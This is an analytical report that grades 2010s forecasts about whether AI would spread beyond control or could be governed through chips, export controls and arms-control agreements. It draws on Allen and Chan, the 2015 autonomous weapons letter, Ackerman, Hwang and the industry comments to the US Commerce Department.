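# How well 2010s predictions about AI proliferation and verifiability held up

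## What was being forecast, and how the forecasts are scored

Between about 2015 and 2019, researchers, defence analysts and campaigners published forecasts about how artificial intelligence (AI) would spread and whether anybody could limit it. Most of these forecasts deal with proliferation and verification. Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more states, companies, groups or individuals. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Some writers expected AI to spread like software and escape control, some thought governments could control it through the hardware it needs, and some thought states could still agree on limits for particular uses, especially weapons. By late 2026, enough has happened to compare the forecasts with the record.

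These forecasts date from a period of quick change. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, 4–1. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), an Oxford research agenda, called AlphaGo the "closest thing to a Sputnik moment" so far, though mostly for people in countries that esteem Go, such as China, Japan and South Korea. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was already replacing other methods in image and speech recognition. In Geneva, states party to a UN convention on conventional weapons began discussing autonomous weapons (those that select and attack targets without further human action) in 2014 and moved the talks to a formal group of experts in 2017. Canada and China published national AI strategies that year, France followed in 2018, and the United States launched its American AI Initiative in 2019.

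### How developers train, copy and run a model

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers give it an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and compare its output with the right answer. They then calculate which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, make all the changes at once, and move on to the next example, repeating this many billions of times. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, counted in single arithmetic operations called FLOP. It grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of passes over that data. Training produces a file of the learned numbers, called the model weights. Running the finished model is called inference.

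Nearly all of this arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can do many of the multiplications at the same time. Graphics chips happened to be good at this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the deep learning era to their first use in training, around 2010 to 2012. AI chips are processors specialised for the same job. For a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given date, developers connect thousands of them. The same paper estimates that a cluster of 20,000 such chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

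From 2010, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, which multiplied it by 350 million over 13 years. The amount of chip computation a dollar bought doubled only every two to two and a half years, a less than hundredfold increase over the same period. Developers made up most of the difference by buying far more chips.

The cost of training the largest AI models has risen sharply since 2019. *GPT-2*, a language model that OpenAI released that year, cost about $43,000 to train, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which bases the estimate on running 32 of Google's AI chips for a week. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) gives the same range for this year's frontier models, though it relies partly on a consultancy's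 estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate.

Copying a trained model, by contrast, can take only hours. On 27 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). K3 is therefore an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. It has 2.8 trillion of them, in a file of 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models. Downloading that file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours. A thief with access to an unpublished model's weights could copy a file of the same size just as fast.

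Running a copied model takes more computing resources than copying it but fewer than training it. A file that size does not fit in the memory of any single chip, and Sastry and colleagues guessed that one running copy of a large model might need a few dozen chips. Serving a large public takes thousands. Inference already accounted for most AI computing when they wrote, and Amazon's cloud business put its share at 90%. Somebody who downloads a frontier model's weights therefore has its capabilities, but can use them only at the scale their own or rented chips allow.

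The price of the final training run also understates what the first developer pays and overstates what a follower must pay. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, much of which a competitor who learns what worked can skip. Better algorithms, which reach the same result with less compute, lower the price further. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, by 2026 a developer could spend less than ten million dollars to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. The cost barrier is high at the frontier but falls quickly within a few years, so the accuracy of a forecast that "AI" would be expensive or cheap depends on whether its author meant frontier models or older ones.

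### Three questions that writers often merged

People who argued about AI control in the 2010s tended to run together three questions: whether building the most capable AI requires scarce hardware, whether capabilities spread once somebody has built them, and whether states can agree on limits and verify them. Someone who thought of AI as software would conclude that control was hopeless because copying is easy, and someone who thought about chips could conclude just as quickly that control was feasible because hardware is scarce, but neither conclusion follows without extra premises.

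Scarce hardware does not by itself stop a capability from spreading. If only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model and one of them publishes the weights, anyone with a modest cluster can have it the same day. A technology that has spread can still be limited. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre describe the international ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban restricts the intended use rather than the laser's power or other technical features, and it has held so far even though lasers are common. Scarcity does not guarantee limits either. Nuclear weapons are harder to build than chemical weapons and far more horrible, yet states have largely renounced chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are worth more to them.

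The questions still affect each other. As a weapon spreads, more governments have to sign and keep any agreement about it. For this reason, Lamberth and Scharre think any attempt to "bottle up" AI would probably fail, but they also think states could prohibit some military applications. Scoring their position as simply optimistic or pessimistic would leave out one of these views.

Arms control means agreements between states to limit the development, possession or use of weapons or related technology. It takes several forms, and a forecast about one is weak evidence about the others. Non-proliferation treaties are meant to keep the underlying technology from spreading. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions prohibit the weapons but not the underlying technology. The New START treaty capped the number of weapons, and other rules restrict only how armies may use a weapon in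 war. Verification also varies. Inspectors check compliance with the chemical weapons treaty, the superpowers relied on their own intelligence to verify the SALT I treaty of 1972, and members of the mine ban only have to be open about destroying their stocks.

Verification is also only one of the things that lead states to agree. Inspection can expose weaknesses that a rival might exploit in a war, so a government may refuse a workable scheme. Dafoe conjectured that six conditions would make cooperation on advanced AI more likely, including a strong shared interest in a deal, trust, consensus on what counts as compliance, low risk if the other side cheats, and verification that is easy, public and rapid. He thought AI looked worse than other domains on four of the six, including verification, but hoped that technical work could improve verification. The scoring therefore treats "verifiable"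 and "agreed" separately.

### The scoring method

Scoring a claim takes four steps: quote it briefly, state what would count against it, fix a date for the evidence, and give a verdict. The evidence runs to early December 2026. There are four verdicts:

- Held: the record matches the claim on its own terms.
- Held in part: the claim had the direction right but missed something it specified, such as the size, the actor or the deadline.
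- Failed: what would count against the claim has happened.
- Untested: the claim's condition never came about, its deadline is still ahead, or public evidence cannot settle it.

Other reviews of forecasts have also given partial credit. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had army scientists grade 81 forecasts from the 1990s on a scale from "not true at all" to "entirely true". The annual State of AI Report (2026) grades its own predictions as hits, partials or misses.

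That review also shows how much the evidence date matters. In 2018 it predicted that the trade war between the United States and China would openly extend to access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. A year later its authors graded the prediction a miss. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, the government rules that forbid sales abroad or require a licence for them. The prediction had a twelve-month deadline, so it would score "held in part" here because it got the direction right but the timing wrong. Without the deadline, it would have held outright. This report holds forecasters to any date they stated and gives undated claims until December 2026, which is generous to the many writers of the period who gave no date.

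Conditional forecasts, which say that something will happen if a stated condition is met, need a separate rule. Kott and Perconti removed the conditions, so if an author wrote that a technology might arrive by 2020 if research went well, they graded the statement that it would arrive. That is reasonable for a list of technologies, but it would distort nearly all arms control forecasts, where the condition (a treaty, a ban, a decision by a great power) is often the substance of the claim. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a better method, in which the forecasting site asks for one probability if an event happens and another if it does not, then scores only the branch that came true. Under this method, a forecast that a weapons ban would hold if states signed it can't be scored until they sign, while a forecast that the weapon would spread without a ban can be scored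 right away.

Under this rule, a writer can avoid ever being proved wrong by attaching an unlikely condition to a forecast, so "untested" counts neither for a claim nor against it. Claims about possibility raise a similar problem. The claim that states could verify a limit on AI chips can't be disproved by years in which no state tries, but a single success would disprove the claim that nobody ever could.

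Numerical accuracy scores are out of reach for a simpler reason, which is that hardly anyone gave probabilities. The usual measure, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it and averages over all $N$ forecasts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose two forecasters each get half their predictions right. If one gave every prediction a 90% probability, their score is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.41. If the other gave every prediction 50%, their score is 0.25. The first forecaster scores worse because they were badly overconfident. The score can't be calculated without a probability, and words such as "likely" don't supply one because people use them for hugely varying degrees of confidence, as Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is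 Long-range Forecasting?*. Some forecasts did include probabilities. Dafoe cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave about a 10% chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two decades, but he added that nobody knew whether the respondents were well calibrated.

### Limits of the exercise

Many of the claims are vague. Dafoe asked for forecasting targets so well specified that no judge would later need to ask "what did you mean", and few public statements of the period come close. Newer forecasts tend to be more specific. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, could check a forecast of 85% on a named coding benchmark by mid-2025, and found that progress had been slower. Muehlhauser's example of an older, vaguer forecast is a 1964 prediction of a central data store with "wide access", which came true in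 different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Forecasts that AI would be "cheap" or "widely available" are vague in the same way. Kott and Perconti excluded such statements, but this report keeps them because they make up much of the debate. It gives an unqualified verdict only when every reasonable reading of a claim supports it, and otherwise states which reading the verdict applies to.

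The larger problem is selection, because the sample was chosen in hindsight and favours claims that people still quote. Muehlhauser noticed that people list prescient or embarrassing examples depending on whether they believe in long-range forecasting. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to avoid this by commissioning researchers to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction. That method does not work for the AI debate, whose best-known participants are known for the very arguments being scored. For example, Tim Hwang's 2018 paper, which Sastry and colleagues credit as among the first to argue for governing AI through its hardware, would probably attract much less notice today if the US had not restricted chip exports four years later. Alarming predictions that did not come true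 can also stay famous, so the bias may not always make forecasters look more accurate.

For the same reason, a total of verdicts would mean little. State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among its 69 graded forecasts, or 57% with half credit for partials. That number has some meaning because the report's authors wrote their predictions to be checked and then graded them all. Still, a reader cannot tell whether 57% is good without knowing how hard the predictions were. Karnofsky, who credits Asimov with about half right, found no clear benchmark either. A percentage for a few dozen well-known claims, some bold and some close to safe bets when they were made, would mostly reflect which claims went on the list.

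## The view that AI would spread like software and escape control

The most pessimistic view about control started from how easily people copy software. Its holders reasoned, roughly, that researchers publish their methods, programmers release code that implements them, and a trained model is a file. Nobody needs a uranium mine or a secret factory to use any of this, because the necessary computers are on general sale. The program that steers a delivery drone around a tree can also steer an armed one. In their view, a government that wanted to stop the spread would have to keep people from copying files and buying ordinary computers, without wrecking a much larger civilian industry that uses the same code.

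On this view, neither export controls nor inspections would work. Export controls rely on precise descriptions of the restricted items, and they work best when few firms make those items and customs officers can physically inspect them. Software can cross a border in seconds, and a definition of "AI" broad enough to matter would also cover email spam filters. Inspectors mostly count and measure physical things, such as missiles in silos, so they would learn little about a weapon whose danger lies in its software.

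### AI as a possible "worst-case scenario"

Allen and Chan developed this view most fully in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (July 2017), a Harvard Belfer Center study written for Jason Matheny, who then ran IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. They compared AI with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology on destructive potential, cost, overlap between civilian and military uses, and difficulty of monitoring. They concluded that AI could be a "worst-case scenario", combining great destructive potential with low cost and easy concealment. Nuclear weapons are enormously destructive but need rare materials and large plants, while malicious software is cheap and easy to hide but has killed few people.

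They made two claims about cost. They thought that a developer could create powerful AI capabilities for under $1 million, and that further copies would be nearly free once a system leaked. The second claim matters even if the first is wrong. If a government spent billions on a system that no small group could build, a single theft would still put it in the hands of anyone with the chips to run it.

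Allen and Chan argued that AI would be hard to monitor, partly because its development has "few if any physical markers". A nuclear programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, which satellites can photograph, while a team writing targeting software looks like any other team of programmers. They also expected more actors to work on AI than on nuclear or aerospace technology, which would give monitors more places to watch. Finally, they thought monitors would struggle to judge the AI in a weapon without direct access to it. Two drones can have the same airframe, camera and explosive charge even though one waits for an operator's command and the other picks its own target. An inspector would have to examine the software to tell them apart, and the owner could install a different version the next day. Few armies would allow such an inspection, because it would show a rival how to defeat the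 weapon.

Allen and Chan hedged more than people who repeat the phrase "worst-case scenario" usually do. They said that cutting-edge AI was expensive, that top researchers were scarce, and that precautions might change AI's profile. They also recommended that the US government study which AI applications it should try to restrict by treaty. Their position is therefore compatible with a few rich organisations leading and many others following cheaply.

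The hedge about cost also weakens the claim about physical markers. A satellite could not spot a project that needs a few researchers and a rack of graphics chips, but it could spot one that needs 20,000 chips and its own power supply. If the most dangerous systems turned out to be the most expensive, they would also be the easiest to find. Allen and Chan's profile is most convincing for AI that is both cheap and dangerous, and in 2017 it was unclear how much AI would be both.

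### The 2015 letter and its "if"

Two years earlier, a much larger group had used similar premises to argue for a treaty. On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, researchers launched the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the letter's main drafters. An early tally from the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2015) counted 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers.

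The signatories' example of an autonomous weapon was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet set criteria. They excluded cruise missiles, as well as drones whose human operators make every targeting decision. They thought autonomous weapons would be feasible in practice "within years, not decades".

They predicted that a worldwide arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if even one of the leading military powers went ahead with the development of such weapons. Since the weapons need no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials, every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It would then be only a matter of time before they reached the black market and, through it, terrorists, dictators and warlords.

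The comparison with the Kalashnikov depends on how that rifle spread. Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marines commando, pointed out in the reply *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* that small wars have been full of Kalashnikovs rather than American M16s largely because of geopolitics. The Soviet Union armed the insurgents it favoured, and after it collapsed its rifles turned up in failed states and dictatorships. If autonomous weapons spread the same way, terrorists would get them from government stocks, and an agreement among governments not to build them could cut off the supply. The letter does not address groups that make their own weapons from hobby drones and downloaded code. In February 2015 a contributor to The Diplomat, citing a forthcoming book by Gabriella Blum and Benjamin Wittes, had already warned that open-source software could make a killer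 robot's program widely available while the hardware became cheaper and more versatile.

The signatories called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", noting that chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and physicists the one against blinding lasers. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who helped organise the letter, told Communications of the ACM that they hoped to spur the UN into a ban. He said that because of the laser ban, no arms company sells such lasers. The signatories evidently believed that states could still prevent the spread of autonomous weapons. Quoting the Kalashnikov line without its "if" turns their conditional warning into a prediction and suggests they thought control was hopeless.

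### The same premises as an argument against a ban

Other writers did think it was hopeless. Two days after the letter, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published *We should not ban 'Killer Robots,' and here's why* (Ackerman, 2015). Its subtitle included the conclusion that "we're not going to be able to prevent them from existing". Evan Ackerman, who covers robotics for the magazine, had already opposed a pre-emptive ban in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, a response to that organisation's first call for one.

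Ackerman's argument, quoted in Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots*, is mostly about commercial drones. Companies and armies both want quadcopters that fly longer, carry more and need less supervision. Ackerman thought small commercial quadcopters might already be as advanced as small military ones, and much cheaper. He argued that nobody would stop the research because everybody wanted delivery drones.

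This shows only that the ingredients will exist, which is less than Ackerman's argument requires. The chemical industry kept operating under the chemical weapons treaty. Ackerman's supporters answered that chemical and biological weapons are harder to make, whereas almost nothing prevents someone from building a killer robot. But the record of chemical and nuclear weapons shows that ease of manufacture does not determine which weapons states give up, though it does make a ban harder to enforce, mainly against small groups that no treaty binds.

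Ackerman also made an argument that did not depend on a ban being futile. Robots might become better than soldiers at telling combatants from civilians, because much of the judgement comes down to questions that sensors can answer, such as whether a person is pointing a weapon at somebody. Ackerman compared this with self-driving cars, where a car that is only 5% more likely to keep its passenger safe is still the better driver. If armed robots could reduce casualties in the same way, people might even have a duty to develop them. *Vice*'s reporter found this the better argument, and remarked that the futility of a ban "isn't really an argument against a ban". That seems right, because an opponent also has to give some reason why a useless ban would do harm.

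Several writers criticized the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. A contributor to *The Diplomat* argued that an ineffective ban would undermine the more realistic option of regulating how armies use the weapons. In 2017 the Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* called a ban "unachievable" and warned that states pursuing one would be standing by while others used civilian robots for unlawful violence. Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, argued that the campaign was too narrow because some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select targets at all. Geist thought the race could not be stopped but still wanted AI researchers to watch developments and build informal diplomatic contacts as a foundation for later arms control agreements.

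Supporters of the letter replied that Ackerman had attacked the wrong proposal. George Dvorsky, who had signed it, stressed in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* that the ban would cover only offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, and that Ackerman had considered only robots that stay within their ethical programming. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Dvorsky interviewed, sympathised with a ban but found it hard to picture how one would come about, because any AI research could end up being used in war.

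Simpson's version of the futility argument was the most careful because it had limits. Simpson argued that a country should accept a ban only if it will "stick" with the country's rivals and enemies too. Simpson thought this perhaps plausible for high-end weapons, where few actors are involved and outsiders can see the industries and test programmes, but "deeply implausible" for low-end weapons that somebody could build in a basement. Simpson also doubted that anyone could ban only offensive weapons, because defending against a swarm takes another swarm, and whether its software recognises machines or people is a minor difference. Even so, Simpson called for serious effort on arms control to limit the harm that cheap killer robots might do within 20 years.

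Ackerman and the letter's signatories agreed on more than their headlines suggest. Both expected the technology to be cheap and thought civilian research would keep advancing it. They disagreed over whether states could keep a weapon rare by agreeing not to build or stockpile it, even though its parts were common. The low price of quadcopters in 2015 could not settle that question.

### What industry told the US Commerce Department

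The argument reached export policy in November 2018, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public which "emerging technologies" mattered for national security and whether it could control them without damaging American leadership. Its list included biotechnology, hypersonics and AI, and the AI category covered neural networks, computer vision, natural language processing and game playing. The department received 245 comments by its January deadline, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, which argued that Washington was turning to a 20th-century tool to deal with a 21st-century problem.

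The most common objection to controls was that the technology had already spread. The Internet Association's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), filed for members including Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft, called broad controls "futile and counterproductive" and said they could not work on technologies "that are already global". The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, wanted the department to leave AI out of the controls altogether. It noted that companies had used expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, since at least the 1980s, and it expected foreign firms to take over sales that American firms could no longer make.

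The *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, made the fullest argument from openness, comparing controls on openly available AI with controls on electricity. It argued that the wider a technology's commercial use, the more legitimate users a rule burdens and the more easily the technology escapes it. Once several countries have a capability, the review reasoned, the knowledge has spread. Even a technology that is still secret may be stolen. Weeks earlier, American prosecutors had charged alleged Chinese hackers with stealing hundreds of gigabytes of data from technology and other companies. The review warned that industrial espionage on that scale could reduce export controls to "window dressing".

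Both groups also cited precedents. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed to its fights over encryption in the 1990s and to a more recent attempt to control hacking tools, which would have covered network defenders as well as attackers. Exemptions for the defenders took three years to work out. The Internet Association pointed to American limits on commercial satellites in the late 1990s, which in its view showed that one country's controls on widely available goods undercut its own lead.

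Some of the objections were about harm to the United States that could occur even if controls kept software from a rival. American law can treat a conversation with a foreign colleague about a controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, and the commenters feared that this would drive talented researchers away. In its *Comments to U.S. Department of Commerce*, the R Street Institute expressed concern for the American lead in open-source AI libraries and cloud platforms. Intel's cloud policy director, Roberts, wrote that controls on a technology still in development could slow its progress.

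Many of the commenters had an interest in the outcome because they sold the products in question or represented firms that did. Their position was also narrower than the claim that AI cannot be controlled. The Internet Association objected to broad or unilateral US controls and asked for narrow ones agreed with all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export rules. But it also proposed to define an emerging technology as one that nobody abroad has or produces, which would have excluded anything that had begun to spread.

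CSIS, a security think tank in Washington, drew a different lesson from the same facts in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. It described the existing system as too close to its Cold War roots, when officials asked whether a technology was "controllable" or already widely available. CSIS wanted new rules for joint ventures, co-production and knowledge transfers, which it regarded as a major source of China's access to technology.

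Jason Matheny, who had commissioned Allen and Chan's study, agreed with industry only about software. In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, a comment for a new research centre at Georgetown University, Matheny (2019) argued that software is a poor target for controls because it is easy to steal or transfer and hard to define legally. He doubted that anyone could list all the algorithms, model weights and datasets that make up AI. He thought a vague rule would lead conscientious researchers to share too little, while brazen ones would exploit the ambiguity. He made an exception for narrow controls on products such as surveillance and censorship tools. He also thought the machines that make AI chips were a promising target, which is the starting point of the rival view.

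Matheny also mentioned that many leading AI researchers were committed to sharing their results, code and data. Much of industry's case depended on that practice, because the commenters were mostly describing published methods and open-source tools, which had spread worldwide. If a company trained a model and kept the weights private, the model would spread only if somebody stole it, rebuilt it or persuaded the company to release it. Such a model was not "already global", although the hacking charges showed that theft was a serious possibility.

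### The claims to check

Some of these statements have to be interpreted before anyone can score them. "Powerful" AI for under $1 million could mean powerful by the standards of 2017 or close to the frontier when it was built, and the scorer has to specify which. The letter's condition counts as met if a major military power develops autonomous weapons for use, because the signatories wrote of "development" and did not require a war. They gave a deadline only for when the weapons would be feasible.

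| Claim | Who made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer can build powerful AI for under $1 million | Allen and Chan | Capabilities from a few years earlier still cost far more than that to reproduce |
| Leaked copies of an AI system are nearly free | Allen and Chan | Outsiders cannot cheaply copy systems that have leaked |
| More actors will develop AI than nuclear or aerospace technology | Allen and Chan | Militarily useful AI stays with a similarly small group |
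| AI development has few if any physical markers | Allen and Chan | Outsiders regularly find major projects from buildings, power use or chip purchases |
| Monitors will struggle to judge a weapon's AI without direct access | Allen and Chan | Somebody demonstrates a reliable method that works from outside |
| Autonomous weapons are feasible within years of 2015, not decades | Future of Life Institute letter | No state could field one by 2025 |
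| If a major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race follows | Future of Life Institute letter | One power pushes ahead and the others hold back |
| Autonomous weapons then become cheap and ubiquitous among significant military powers | Future of Life Institute letter | They stay expensive, or only a few armies have them |
| They then reach the black market and terrorists | Future of Life Institute letter | Armies mass-produce them for years and no armed group obtains any |
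| States cannot achieve a ban on autonomous weapons | Heritage Foundation | A ban enters into force with the major military powers inside it |
| A ban would not prevent autonomous weapons from existing | Ackerman | States adopt a ban and the weapons do not appear |
| Broad export controls on AI software are futile | Internet Association | A broad control keeps a rival from a software capability for years |
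| If the United States restricts AI exports, foreign firms take over the sales | Center for Data Innovation | The United States restricts them and buyers find no foreign substitute |

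## The view that AI could be controlled through its hardware

A smaller group of writers focused on hardware. They mostly accepted that nobody could stop code, published methods or trained models from spreading. But training a large model takes specialised chips, which a few companies make in a few places, so a government might still be able to stop those chips, or the machines for making them, from crossing a border.

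### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea predates most of the deep learning boom. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern first posted in March 2012 and later updated, is mainly about simulating a human brain on a computer. That would take far more computing power than existed in 2012, and the growth of computing power depended on Moore's law, the decades-long trend towards more transistors per chip. Gwern argued that governments could slow the trend by regulating a handful of factories, since only five manufacturers could make the newest generation of chips, compared with twenty for an older one.

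Gwern argued that regulation would slow progress even if it pushed production into smaller, scattered factories, because losing the large factories' cost advantage would raise prices. Gwern also conceded that AI written from scratch might need much less computing power than a simulated brain, if somebody found efficient algorithms. Restricting chips could then change which technology arrived first without preventing either.

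A year earlier, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had reached the opposite conclusion in a paper on AI arms races. They argued that AI research, unlike a nuclear programme, needs only skilled people and computing hardware, so checking an agreement would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers across whole countries. They assumed that every country had the necessary hardware. Whether that is true depends on whether dangerous AI needs only an ordinary computer or thousands of scarce chips, which nobody could settle in 2011.

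In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that efforts to limit the spread of code were unlikely to succeed fully, because some people would not comply and well-funded actors could steal the code. They asked when it might be feasible to monitor the inputs to AI, including hardware, talent, code and data.

### Hwang's case for looking at chips

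A month later, Hwang (2018) argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that how chips are designed and where they are made affect who can build AI, where people can use it and who can govern it. He complained that most writers mentioned computing power only as one reason for AI's recent progress. Hwang had worked at Google and attended the Oxford workshop behind the malicious use report.

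His argument starts with the growing specialisation of AI chips. Most developers already used graphics chips rather than ordinary processors for neural networks, and companies were moving beyond these to chips that could be reconfigured after purchase or were built for one purpose. Google reported that its AI chip ran trained models 15 to 30 times faster than the graphics chips and ordinary processors of the time, though Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics chips, objected that the comparison left out its latest hardware. Custom chips cost so much to develop that they pay off only in large quantities.

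Specialisation was also moving training and inference onto different hardware. Training needs precise arithmetic and fast access to memory, and the newer chips had been weak at both, so Hwang expected training to stay mostly in large data centres with graphics chips. Inference could move into phones, cars and cameras as low-power chips improved. He predicted that the most sophisticated models would come from "a small number of locations", run by whoever could afford to own or rent the computing power, and that the finished models would then spread widely.

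This complicates the case for hardware control. Someone who runs a model on their own device doesn't need a cloud company, which might notice misuse and cut them off. A model built permanently into a chip is also hard to correct after sale. Hwang expected regulators to respond by putting more duties on companies that create models, to be met before the models are distributed. His view of how finished models spread was close to Allen and Chan's, but he disagreed with them about the development stage, which they had described as having few physical markers.

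### The chip supply chain in the late 2010s

A design firm such as Nvidia designs the circuit for an AI chip but owns no factory, so it sends the design to a contract manufacturer, or foundry, which builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern, add material and check for faults. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. In 2019, leading AI chips were typically 16-nanometre or newer.

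Hwang covered design and fabrication but not the lithography machines. Khan (2019) called them the "primary choke-point" in China's supply of AI chips in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that Jason Matheny founded. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, cost over $100 million each and come only from the Dutch company ASML. Immersion machines, the next most advanced, make chips from the 45 to the 7 nanometre generation, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan sell them. Khan's CSET colleague Flynn (2020) gave national shares for chip-making equipment of all kinds in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*.

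| Step | Who held it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Design of graphics chips | Nvidia 73%, AMD the rest (2017) | Hwang |
| Design of reconfigurable chips | Xilinx 53%, Intel 36% (2016) | Hwang |
| Contract fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan 59%, GlobalFoundries 11%, UMC of Taiwan 9%, SMIC of China 6% (2016) | Hwang |
| Chip-making equipment | United States 47%, Japan 30%, Netherlands 17% | Flynn |
| Immersion lithography machines | ASML dominant, Nikon the only other supplier | Khan |
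| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML alone | Khan |

The shares for design and fabrication include chips for games, phones and other products, so they are only a rough guide to who could supply AI developers. The barriers to entry were a better guide. A single advanced factory could cost up to $20 billion, and ASML could not build its best machines fast enough to meet demand, even after decades of practice. The supply chain also crossed borders at every stage, and according to Khan, neither the United States nor China could make leading AI chips entirely at home.

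Governments already treated chips as strategic goods. The United States reviewed exports of powerful computers to some countries, and in 2015 it restricted sales of advanced processors to Chinese sites linked to the supercomputer Tianhe-2. It also blocked Chinese investors from buying American chip companies. China used 57% of the world's chips in 2014 but had only about 6% of the most advanced factories in 2015. Its government planned to direct $100 billion to $150 billion of public and private money into the industry. Hwang inferred that rivalry over AI would largely be rivalry over the chip supply chain, which would make Taiwan's trade and investment policies more important.

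### Computing power in place of data

The last step of the argument concerned data, which many people then saw as the main advantage of large technology companies. Hwang described research that used computation to generate training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with no records of human games. A robot arm could practise on virtual objects far more often than on real ones. Other researchers used computers to search for better neural network designs, automating some of the work engineers usually did.

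If these methods spread, a farm machinery company's long records would lose some of their value, because a company with enough chips could simulate the machinery. He expected the benefits to go to companies such as Google and Facebook. He also saw limits, since self-play needs a competitive task and a simulation is useful only if someone understands what it imitates, which makes a robot easier to simulate than a crowd. The shift was convenient for anyone who hoped to govern AI, because it made progress depend more on chips, the input that governments could most easily find.

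Hwang concluded that hardware was "more centralized, more able to be monitored" and less able to evade control than software and data. This is a modest claim, because hardware could be easier to monitor than software and still be very hard to monitor. He called hardware policy a possible "useful addition" to existing tools, and had in mind subsidies and design standards as well as export controls. His concerns included surveillance, lost jobs and corporate power as well as conflict between states. Sastry and colleagues later made the argument more systematically, noting that officials can detect large computing clusters, deny people chips and count computing power, and that few companies control the supply.

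### Proposals to control chip-making equipment

In August 2018, Dafoe was still asking what options existed for closing off AI research or "assets (like compute)". In a January 2019 comment to the Commerce Department, Matheny proposed controlling the machines that make chips, and his centre then developed the argument for doing so.

Flynn agreed with industry about general AI software. He compared free software libraries to a machinist's shop, which anyone can use to make specialised tools. The libraries' owners want them to spread, so they have no reason to prevent copying. Like Matheny, he made an exception for narrow uses such as censorship, but he thought existing rules could cover them.

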